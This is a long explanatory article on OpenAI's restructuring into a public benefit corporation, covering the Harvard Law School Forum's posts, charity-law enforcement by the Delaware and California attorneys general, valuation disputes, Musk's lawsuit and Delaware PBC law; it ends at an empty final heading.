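# The Harvard Law School Forum on OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation

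## What did OpenAI propose, and what has the Harvard Forum published about it?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since October 2025 a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, has run its business. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company and owned about a quarter of it at the time of the change. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether, but it dropped that plan the following May. The episode raised an old question of charity law, who may hold a charity to its purpose, and a newer one about companies that promise investors a return and the public a benefit.

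Corporate lawyers discuss such matters on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (the Forum), a blog of short posts on company law and finance.

### The Forum and its posts

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard Law School professor, founded the Forum in 2006. He directs the school's Program on Corporate Governance, which operates the Forum, and two other programs at the school co-sponsor it. According to its own description, *About the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance*, the Forum has published more than 10,000 posts by more than 5,000 contributors. The editors solicit most of the posts. The sponsoring programs take no position on corporate governance questions, so posts about OpenAI's restructuring express their authors' views rather than Harvard's.

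The Forum's roundup for 14–20 November 2025 lists contributions from partners at large law firms, a human-resources association, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The next *Weekly Roundup* (2025) covers shareholder activism, retirement savings and a court challenge to a chief executive's pay. A private company controlled by a charity is an unusual subject among these.

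The Forum's posts include law firm memos and professors' summaries of academic papers. Law firms write memos to tell clients what a new event or rule means for them. Foley & Lardner (2024), for example, drew "lessons and key takeaways" for founders, directors and investors from OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, in a memo published on the firm's own site. Such memos are quick and practical but seldom defend a thesis. Professors do defend a thesis in their summaries, but they compress a long argument into a page or two and leave out most of the evidence, so a doubtful reader has to consult the full paper.

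### Three legal terms

A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It may earn money but must use it for its stated purpose, and The Fletcher School explains that its directors may not take a share of the earnings for themselves. Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and those it serves, which mainly means the stockholders in an ordinary company and the mission in a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must weigh that benefit along with the stockholders' returns and the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct. In most other respects it is a normal company that sells shares and can pay dividends.

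### From nonprofit to capped profit

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The board controlled everything, and its directors chose their own successors. Nobody had a claim on profits, and the laboratory made none because it had no products. It relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) puts at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google, worth at least $50 million from each.

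By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to give that much. The board therefore moved the business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company, and raised money from investors, including $1 billion from Microsoft.

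Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that the nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and, it appears, had no obligation except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. Every investor received a written warning that it would be wise to regard the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49% of the operating company, but it had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Microsoft learned of it only moments beforehand.

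Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. According to Gadinis (2026), the cap for the 2019 investors was 100 times their investment. At that cap, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, however large OpenAI became.

OpenAI also reworded its mission at this point, dropping the phrase about financial return. Fried and Reiter give the 2019 mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity" and the 2025 mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safe". OpenAI, however, dates the shorter version to 2019 and describes building safe AGI as its main way to achieve that mission.

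### The investors' condition and the plan of December 2024

In 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report from the time that the company had promised investors it would remove the profit cap within two years. Fried and Reiter rely on a later Reuters report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, attached a similar condition to new funding.

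The cap mattered to investors because OpenAI was raising money on the prospect of becoming one of the most valuable companies in history. A high cap costs nothing to an investor who hopes to triple the money, but it may cost a great deal to one who is betting on that outcome. Every dollar above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit would lose whatever investors gained from the cap's removal, unless it received something in exchange. Both conditions, as reported, concerned the cap. Neither report mentions investors insisting that the nonprofit give up control.

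On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up its claim on profits above the cap and receive shares instead, at a value that independent financial advisers would set. All stockholders would share in the profits in proportion to their holdings, without limit. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors, at the scale of capital it now needed, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

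OpenAI was less direct about control. It wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Readers with quite different interests took this to mean that the nonprofit would lose control. Fried and Reiter write that the nonprofit was meant to be a significant stockholder without control. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, saw a typical PBC beside a wholly separate charity with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security". The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), says that the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business.

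### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI withdrew half of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The company told employees that it had changed course after conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval it needed.

The business would still become a PBC, and the cap would still go. In a letter to employees quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman called the result "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" and "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". It was simpler, but it also changed who would be paid if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, which readers could easily miss in headlines about the nonprofit retaining control. The sums were already large, with Fortune (2025) giving OpenAI's reported market value that week as $300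 billion.

### The structure since 28 October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general had agreed, on conditions, not to object. (Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its founding aims went on until a jury ruled against it on 18 May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.) At closing, OpenAI's *Our structure* gives these holdings in OpenAI Group PBC:

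| Holder | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

These ownership figures are a poor guide to who controls the company. Under the charter of OpenAI Group PBC, the Foundation alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. It needs only one share of a special class of stock, Class N, to hold this power. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board. The Fletcher School infers from the same stake that the nonprofit's board has in effect surrendered nearly three-quarters of its control, which is inconsistent with the charter.

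The other stockholders have one power over the board: holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation may remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choosing. If votes are proportional to shares, any removal at closing would also have needed Microsoft's support, because employees and the other investors had about 64% of the non-Foundation votes, just short of two-thirds.

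The Foundation's directors have so far mostly appointed themselves to the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Seven of the eight, including Altman, serve on both boards. The eighth, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. OpenAI committed to having a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

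All stockholders now share profits in proportion to their holdings. Under the cap, the nonprofit received only what remained after investors and employees had reached their limits, which could have been nothing or most of the value of an enormously profitable company. The Foundation now has a claim to 26% of everything the company distributes, starting with the first dollar, though that percentage will fall if the company issues new shares to others. The Foundation is therefore better off than before if OpenAI succeeds modestly, but probably worse off if it succeeds spectacularly.

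The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares later at a set price, which restores some of its share of the gains if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. It receives the additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The Foundation's 26% stake was valued at $130 billion, which implies a company worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would put the company's value above $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI describes the additional equity only as "significant", so an outsider cannot work out how much of the Foundation's old claim it replaces. OpenAI also writes that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That statement depends on the warrant, because Microsoft's holding was slightly larger than the Foundation's on the closing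 figures.

### What the Forum has published

The Forum's posts that bear on this history include one from before the restructuring and one from after it:

- **28 October 2023.** Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe how Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI and already a PBC, gave a trust the power to elect a growing number of its directors.
- **11 May 2026.** Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce the danger from directors who can override investors and whom investors did not choose.

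The first is background. It appeared three weeks before the attempt to dismiss Altman and does not discuss OpenAI. John Morley, who teaches law at Yale, wrote it with David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. They disclose in their opening paragraph that all three served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing the trust, so they are a good source on what the designers intended but a weaker one on whether the design will work.

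Jesse Fried is a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter is a doctoral candidate there. Their post is a standard academic summary of their paper, published eight days after the paper's date. It goes straight from the 2023 crisis to the finished structure of 2025, omitting the December plan, the reversal in May and the size of the Foundation's stake, all of which the paper covers. The post also omits Fried's disclosure in the paper that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses.

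Some legal scholarship on OpenAI that is easy to mistake for the Forum's was published elsewhere. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen (2025), appeared in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a separate publication. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* for a blog at Columbia Law School and, as specialists in tax and nonprofit law, approached the subject from the charity's perspective. Fried and Reiter take the investors' perspective, as writers on corporate governance generally do. Their post does not discuss whether the nonprofit received a fair price for its claim on the profits above the cap, or who could have sued if it had not.

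## Who could enforce the charitable purpose, and what did they obtain?

Charity law governs whether the nonprofit gave up too much and who could object on its behalf. Nonprofit-law specialists, advocacy groups, OpenAI's lawyers and two state attorneys general argued over both questions.

### Why a charity's assets stay bound to its purpose

In OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, the founders declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and ruled out any private benefit from its income or assets. California courts treat everything such a corporation owns as the property of a charitable trust. A charity that accepts money for its declared purposes must use it for them, just as if the donor had expressly required it. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations collected the leading cases in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent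 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. A charity's directors may sell an asset, but the proceeds remain charitable. If they swap a valuable claim for a less valuable one, charitable wealth passes into private hands.

Directors who want to change a nonprofit's charitable purpose usually need a court's approval. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, of UCLA School of Law, explain the test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one. They thought OpenAI could plausibly argue only impracticability, a ground that courts rarely apply. In their view, investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would not satisfy it. They also doubted that grants for health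 care, education and science came close to the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The nonprofit kept its stated mission, so OpenAI did not have to make this argument in court.

Stockholders can sue directors who neglect their interests, but a charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are often a group too large and vague for any member to represent. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A charity might face constant lawsuits if every beneficiary could sue, but its directors would be unaccountable if nobody could, so American states have the attorney general represent the beneficiaries.

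A private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf, as a "relator". Elon Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis asked California for that status. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing, records that Attorney General Bonta's office refused them in April 2025. Musk could still pursue his own claims as a donor, but not on the public's behalf.

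### Why two states had a say

Delaware had authority because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there, and a corporation's home state normally governs its directors' duties. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

California had authority because the nonprofit operated there. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property in California. It also lets the attorney general demand documents and sworn testimony. The petitioners anticipated the objection that only Delaware law governed OpenAI's internal affairs. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California decision that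 recognizes an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the matter. They argued that Delaware law could govern OpenAI's bylaws and meetings while California law protected the assets the nonprofit had built up in California.

OpenAI declined to argue about how far California's power reached while it was cooperating with the California and Delaware attorneys general. It later signed an agreement that recited the California statute and accepted the jurisdiction of a San Francisco court. No judge had to decide the question, and in practice OpenAI needed both states not to block the restructuring.

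### What was the nonprofit's interest worth?

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the business and owned the right to all profits above the investors' caps, as well as a small ordinary stake. Of these, only the small stake was easy to price. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts it at about 2%, based on a 2023 press report.

The value of the claim to profits above the caps depended on the unlikely prospect of enormous profits. If OpenAI has a one in fifty chance of eventually earning $5 trillion above the caps, the claim is worth $100 billion, before any discount for the wait. If the chance is one in ten, it is worth $500 billion. Reasonable people can disagree by that much about OpenAI's prospects, and OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps.

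Control is even harder to value, because there is no market in control of leading AI companies. A commercial buyer would want control in order to earn more, while the nonprofit could also use it to delay a product or share the technology at the expense of profit. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general that April, argued that no sum of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. Chan Loui and Horwitz would have allowed a sale if the nonprofit received fair market value, including compensation for the loss of control, and afterwards had an independent board and a program of monitoring AI companies.

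In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk made a $97.4 billion offer. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* interpreted it as a bid for all the nonprofit's assets, including both control of the business and the profits above the caps. In January, press reports had valued the stake OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit at about $30 billion. Chan Loui told Fortune (2025) that the bid "sets a floor". The board did not have to accept it, but if directors gave up the same assets for less, they would have to explain why the assets were worth less or why their own deal was better.

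The board rejected the bid within days. According to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's executives were by then considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly as a defense against hostile takeovers. The nonprofit's power over the company's board, which the attorneys general later made a condition, was therefore also somewhat useful to OpenAI's management.

Musk's bid was weak evidence of what the assets would sell for, because he owned a competitor, xAI, and may have preferred never to pay. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The bid still helped the attorneys general because it forced OpenAI to defend a low valuation in public. That pressure eased in May, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and argued that this made the bid irrelevant.

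The roughly $130 billion in shares that the Foundation received in October 2025 exceeded Musk's $97.4 billion bid by about $33 billion, but that difference does not measure what the Foundation gained by refusing him. Musk was bidding for control, which the Foundation kept. It received its shares in exchange for its economic claims only. OpenAI's valuation had also risen between the two dates. The bid was about a third of the $300 billion at which reports then valued OpenAI, while the October stake was 26% of a company worth about $500 billion. Neither figure includes a separate price for the profits above the caps, which were what the nonprofit gave up.

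The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion but left the full calculation to others, so the figure is more an accusation than a valuation. Bonta's office recorded that it relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". In a Tufts Now interview, *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, notes that the nonprofit's 26% stake is far below what nonprofits received in some earlier conversions. He wants both attorneys general to give their reasons, which is fair because the full terms of the caps and the warrant remain secret.

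### The case against the plan, and OpenAI's reply

Critics of the December 2024 plan agreed that it was unlawful but disagreed about the remedy. The Not for Private Gain letter, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, called for the nonprofit to stay in charge. It argued that the charitable purpose, as worded, is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is one way of pursuing that purpose, so OpenAI could not justify giving up control merely by showing that it would then build AGI faster. The letter added that under Delaware law a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose is beyond the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it.

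Their most practical argument was that by letting the plan through, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings would have given up most of their power to intervene later. An attorney general can act against nonprofit directors who neglect their organization's purpose. Once an ordinary PBC ran the business, only its stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and stockholders have strong reason to want more profit.

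The petitioners in California had less faith in the nonprofit. They accepted that the 2019 reorganization was lawful, but only because the nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. The board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but investors and employees got the decision reversed. The petitioners concluded that this board could no longer protect the assets. They asked Bonta to sue, establish the assets' full value and transfer them to one or more independent charities. They wanted him to follow the approach California regulators took in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers that became businesses had to fund independent foundations.

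OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May 2025, ten days after the company dropped the part of the plan that drew most of the criticism. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that there would be no sale, no conversion of the nonprofit and no change of control. They said the nonprofit had transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019 at fair market value, based on an independent valuation. They argued that employees' shares served the mission because OpenAI could not otherwise recruit the people it needed, and that the health-care cases did not apply because they rested on a statute about health facilities. They also said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual structure, so keeping that structure would endanger the mission too.

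This was a good answer on control, since the petitioners had attacked a plan that no longer existed, but it was much weaker on money. OpenAI's own lawyers described the nonprofit's charitable assets as principally its "capped and residual equity stakes", and the residual stake was the claim to profits above the caps. The nonprofit was still going to exchange that claim for shares, and it needed a fair price whether or not it kept control. The lawyers promised a "substantial equity stake" but gave no figure. In a follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain also objected that the new company's directors would not have a primary duty to advance the charitable mission.

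### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, on largely parallel terms. The main conditions, as they appear in the California text, are these:

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and may remove them | The Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N stock that carries this power |
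| Major decisions | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors | The right lasts only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock |
| Safety | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit | The 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public |
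| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's own board judges who is independent |
| Resources | The company must give the Foundation staff, research and technology without charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word in a disagreement | The duty covers what the Foundation reasonably requires |
| Reporting | The company must publish a progress report at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter | There is no list of what the report must contain |
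| Warning | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights | Notice does not amount to a veto |

Some terms apply only in California, including a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter sat on both boards at closing, and the training is a modest remedy for that conflict.

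If the Foundation gave the required 21 days' notice that it had decided to approve a sale of the company, Bonta's office could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the deal, but it would still have to go to court to stop the sale. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken it must persuade the attorney general to act.

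Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose". Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to the mission. The main losses it identified were the caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. It also noted that the attorneys general now supervise a nonprofit that manages much less of the business, but have specific promises to enforce. Failure to publish an annual report, for example, is easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty, which requires second-guessing the directors' judgment.

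Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it fired Altman in 2023, but his return within days supports Weissman's larger point. The attorneys general could preserve the nonprofit's legal powers, but they could not supply directors willing to use them against the wishes of staff and investors.

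### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued in federal court in California in August 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the claims that reached trial rested on those gifts. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and had unjustly enriched themselves in doing so. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI denied that Musk's donations, which had reached it indirectly, had created a trust he could enforce.

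Others used the case to argue for the public's interest. Jennings filed a brief in December 2024 that, according to Chan Loui and Horwitz, warned that the parties were paying too little attention to that interest. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, represented by Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, offered a brief supporting Musk that described nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard" that had helped OpenAI to recruit. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the same passages to Bonta as praise for the 2019 structure. This was easier to do because the company had by then promised to keep the nonprofit in control.

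Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, but she let the central claims go forward. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, she refused to dismiss the suit or grant summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on that ground because Musk had offered a timeline that put his claims within the time limit.

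Timing decided Musk's case. He had three years to sue, which put the cutoff at August 2021, three years before his complaint. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, so he needed a later breach, and his lawyers pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had waited too long.

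The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). Tufts Now wrote soon afterwards that Musk's lawyers reportedly planned to appeal.

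Because the jury found that Musk's claims came too late, it did not decide whether his gifts had created an enforceable charitable trust, or whether OpenAI's leaders had breached one by building a business on the nonprofit's work. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which was that Musk had forfeited any remedy by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing company. The verdict also does not establish whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose after the attorney general has refused to let him sue on the public's behalf, or whether a 26% stake and a warrant were a fair price for the profits above the caps.

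Bonta could still take up the questions about OpenAI's own conduct. In the memorandum, his office expressly reserved all its rights and made its agreement depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI told it. But unless that information proves wrong or incomplete, he would be challenging a transaction his office had agreed not to object to.

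## How far does public benefit corporation law restrain the pursuit of profit?

The attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, but OpenAI Group PBC is a business, and its directors' duties come from Delaware company law. In their Forum post, Fried and Reiter write that these duties do not constrain the people guarding the mission, because directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security and may put the mission ahead of profit on everything else. Not for Private Gain made the opposite complaint in its letter of May 2025. It called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", because only large stockholders could enforce it and none was known to have done so. The two complaints can both be right, because Delaware law gives a PBC's directors wide discretion to favor either the mission or profit.

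### The statute, provision by provision

Delaware's PBC law is more than a decade old. *Public Benefit Corporations*, in the Delaware Code, contains its eight short sections. Under the first, section 361, the ordinary rules for corporations still apply wherever the PBC rules do not differ.

Section 362 requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any aim can qualify, because the law defines a benefit as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. OpenAI's aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity qualifies, and so would a much narrower aim, such as supporting local choirs. The law sets no minimum amount of benefit.

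Section 363 bars nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI could not have merged its nonprofit into the new company. Section 364 requires stock certificates to state conspicuously that the company is a PBC.

Section 365 requires the board, in managing the company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. The statute does not rank or weight these three, so a board could plausibly say it was balancing them whether it favored stockholders nearly always or seldom.

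Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Someone challenging an informed and disinterested decision must show that no sensible person would have approved it. Directors also owe no duty to people merely because those people are meant to receive the public benefit, so a member of the public cannot sue OpenAI's directors for failing to benefit humanity.

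Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance profit against other interests, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Directors whose wealth is largely in company shares may therefore still count as disinterested when they favor profit. If they have no conflict, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of Delaware's sections 102(b)(7) and 145, unless the charter makes it so. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and section 145 lets the company cover their legal costs. Directors who get the balance wrong are therefore unlikely to pay damages or legal costs themselves.

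Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The directors choose the objectives and the standards, and nobody outside the company has to check the report. A charter may require more frequent reports, publication or outside certification. The attorneys general required OpenAI to publish a report every year, and Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that the first was due soon.

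### Who may sue, before and after a stock market listing

Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a company value of $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. An employee with $5 million in shares would need to join with about 2,000 colleagues who had as much. The dollar threshold has probably risen since the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that was still 26% of the company, the threshold was about $15 billion.

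The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue alone, but neither is a likely plaintiff. The Foundation can replace the company's directors without going to court, and it would mostly be suing members of its own board. Microsoft has a large financial interest in OpenAI's profits.

For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. If OpenAI listed at $500 billion, the $2 million figure would apply, and a stockholder would need 0.0004% of the company, one five-thousandth of the 2% required at an unlisted company. A modest pension fund or a wealthy individual could qualify. Investors who thought the board was giving up too much profit for the mission could also qualify, and they would probably outnumber those who thought it was giving up too little. Either group would still have to overcome the protection in section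 365(b).

The 2% rule applies until OpenAI lists, and the company has taken the first steps toward a listing. It filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator in June 2026, according to ABC News (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Dina (*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026) reports that in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. The next month Altman ruled out 2026, saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

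Not for Private Gain looked for reported cases in May 2025 and found none in which a court had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission at a stockholder's request. Michael Dorff of UCLA School of Law, who has written a book on becoming a PBC, signed its letter. Weiss repeats the finding in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* but relies on the same letter, so this is not independent confirmation. There may be no cases because the threshold for suing is too high, because directors are too well protected, or because most PBCs keep their promises. In any case, directors have no ruling that shows what balance of interests a court would reject.

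### One delayed release under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release and expects it to earn $5 billion over the next six months. The safety staff want to spend those six months on more tests, and no regulation requires the delay.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, on the prevailing view, directors must serve the stockholders and may help other people only as a means to the stockholders' long-term gain. The board could still delay releasing the model, because it could reasonably conclude that a harmful release would lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, and would cost more than $5 billion. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess informed directors who have no conflicts of interest, unless they acted in bad faith or wasted the company's money irrationally. Weiss cites scholars who think this makes the duty to stockholders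 practically unenforceable unless directors openly admit to disregarding it. Directors would therefore take a real risk if they recorded that they expected the delay to lose money overall and chose it for humanity's sake.

Those candid directors would be much safer in a PBC under the default rules. They could write in the minutes that public safety was worth more than the lost $5 billion, provided that a sensible person could agree. The rules permit the delay but do not require it, so the directors would be equally safe if they studied the risks, decided that the $5 billion mattered more and released the model at once. The balancing duty also applies when the board sells the company, because the PBC statute makes no exception for a sale. An ordinary board selling for cash generally may consider only the stockholders' interests.

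OpenAI Group PBC's charter has a stricter rule, which the attorneys general made a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission and, in the Delaware text quoted by Not for Private Gain, "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If the delay is a safety issue, directors who released the model to collect the $5 billion would break the charter.

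However, the clause does not always favor delay. Directors could decide that the mission required a prompt release because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. They could also argue that OpenAI needed the revenue to pay for safety research. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the directors wanted the revenue for the mission or simply for profit, because the difference lies in their reasons.

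The clause may also conflict with the statute, because Section 365(a) requires a board to balance three interests and the clause tells directors to ignore one of them on certain issues. A Delaware charter can regulate directors' powers only in ways that do not contradict state law. A stockholder could argue that the balancing duty is mandatory and the clause is therefore invalid. OpenAI could answer that its board still balances all three interests across the business, and that investors bought their shares with the clause in the charter. OpenAI probably has the better argument, since Delaware's courts give companies great freedom in writing their charters, but the point appears untested.

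If the clause is valid, it may also let more people sue. The 2% threshold applies to suits to enforce the balancing requirement. A claim that directors considered profit on a safety issue is arguably different, so a stockholder below the threshold might be able to bring it. The attorneys general can instead rely on their agreements with OpenAI.

### Advertising, prices and lobbying

Before the restructuring, the capped-profit company's operating agreement gave the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's published principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" on all matters. In its May 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to have the same priority written into the new company's charter. It also asked for either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other means of enforcement in the charter. The attorneys general obtained the priority only for safety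 and security, and on other matters the directors have the ordinary balancing duty.

OpenAI has not publicly explained the limits of "safety and security". The agreements say the term includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but Not For Private Gain could find no description of what else OpenAI thinks it covers. The group had earlier regretted that the safety and security clause does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with a public mission. The clause almost certainly does not cover a change in subscription prices.

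Advertising is a harder example. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced personalized ads in January 2026, after insisting for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. A director could defend the ads as a way to pay for free access and so spread the benefits of AI, in line with the announcement's title, "Our Approach to Advertising and Expanding Access". A critic could reply that users are among the people materially affected and that personalized advertising gives the company a reason to exploit what they tell it. A board that had considered both arguments could lawfully decide either way.

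### Would an ordinary corporation have done as well?

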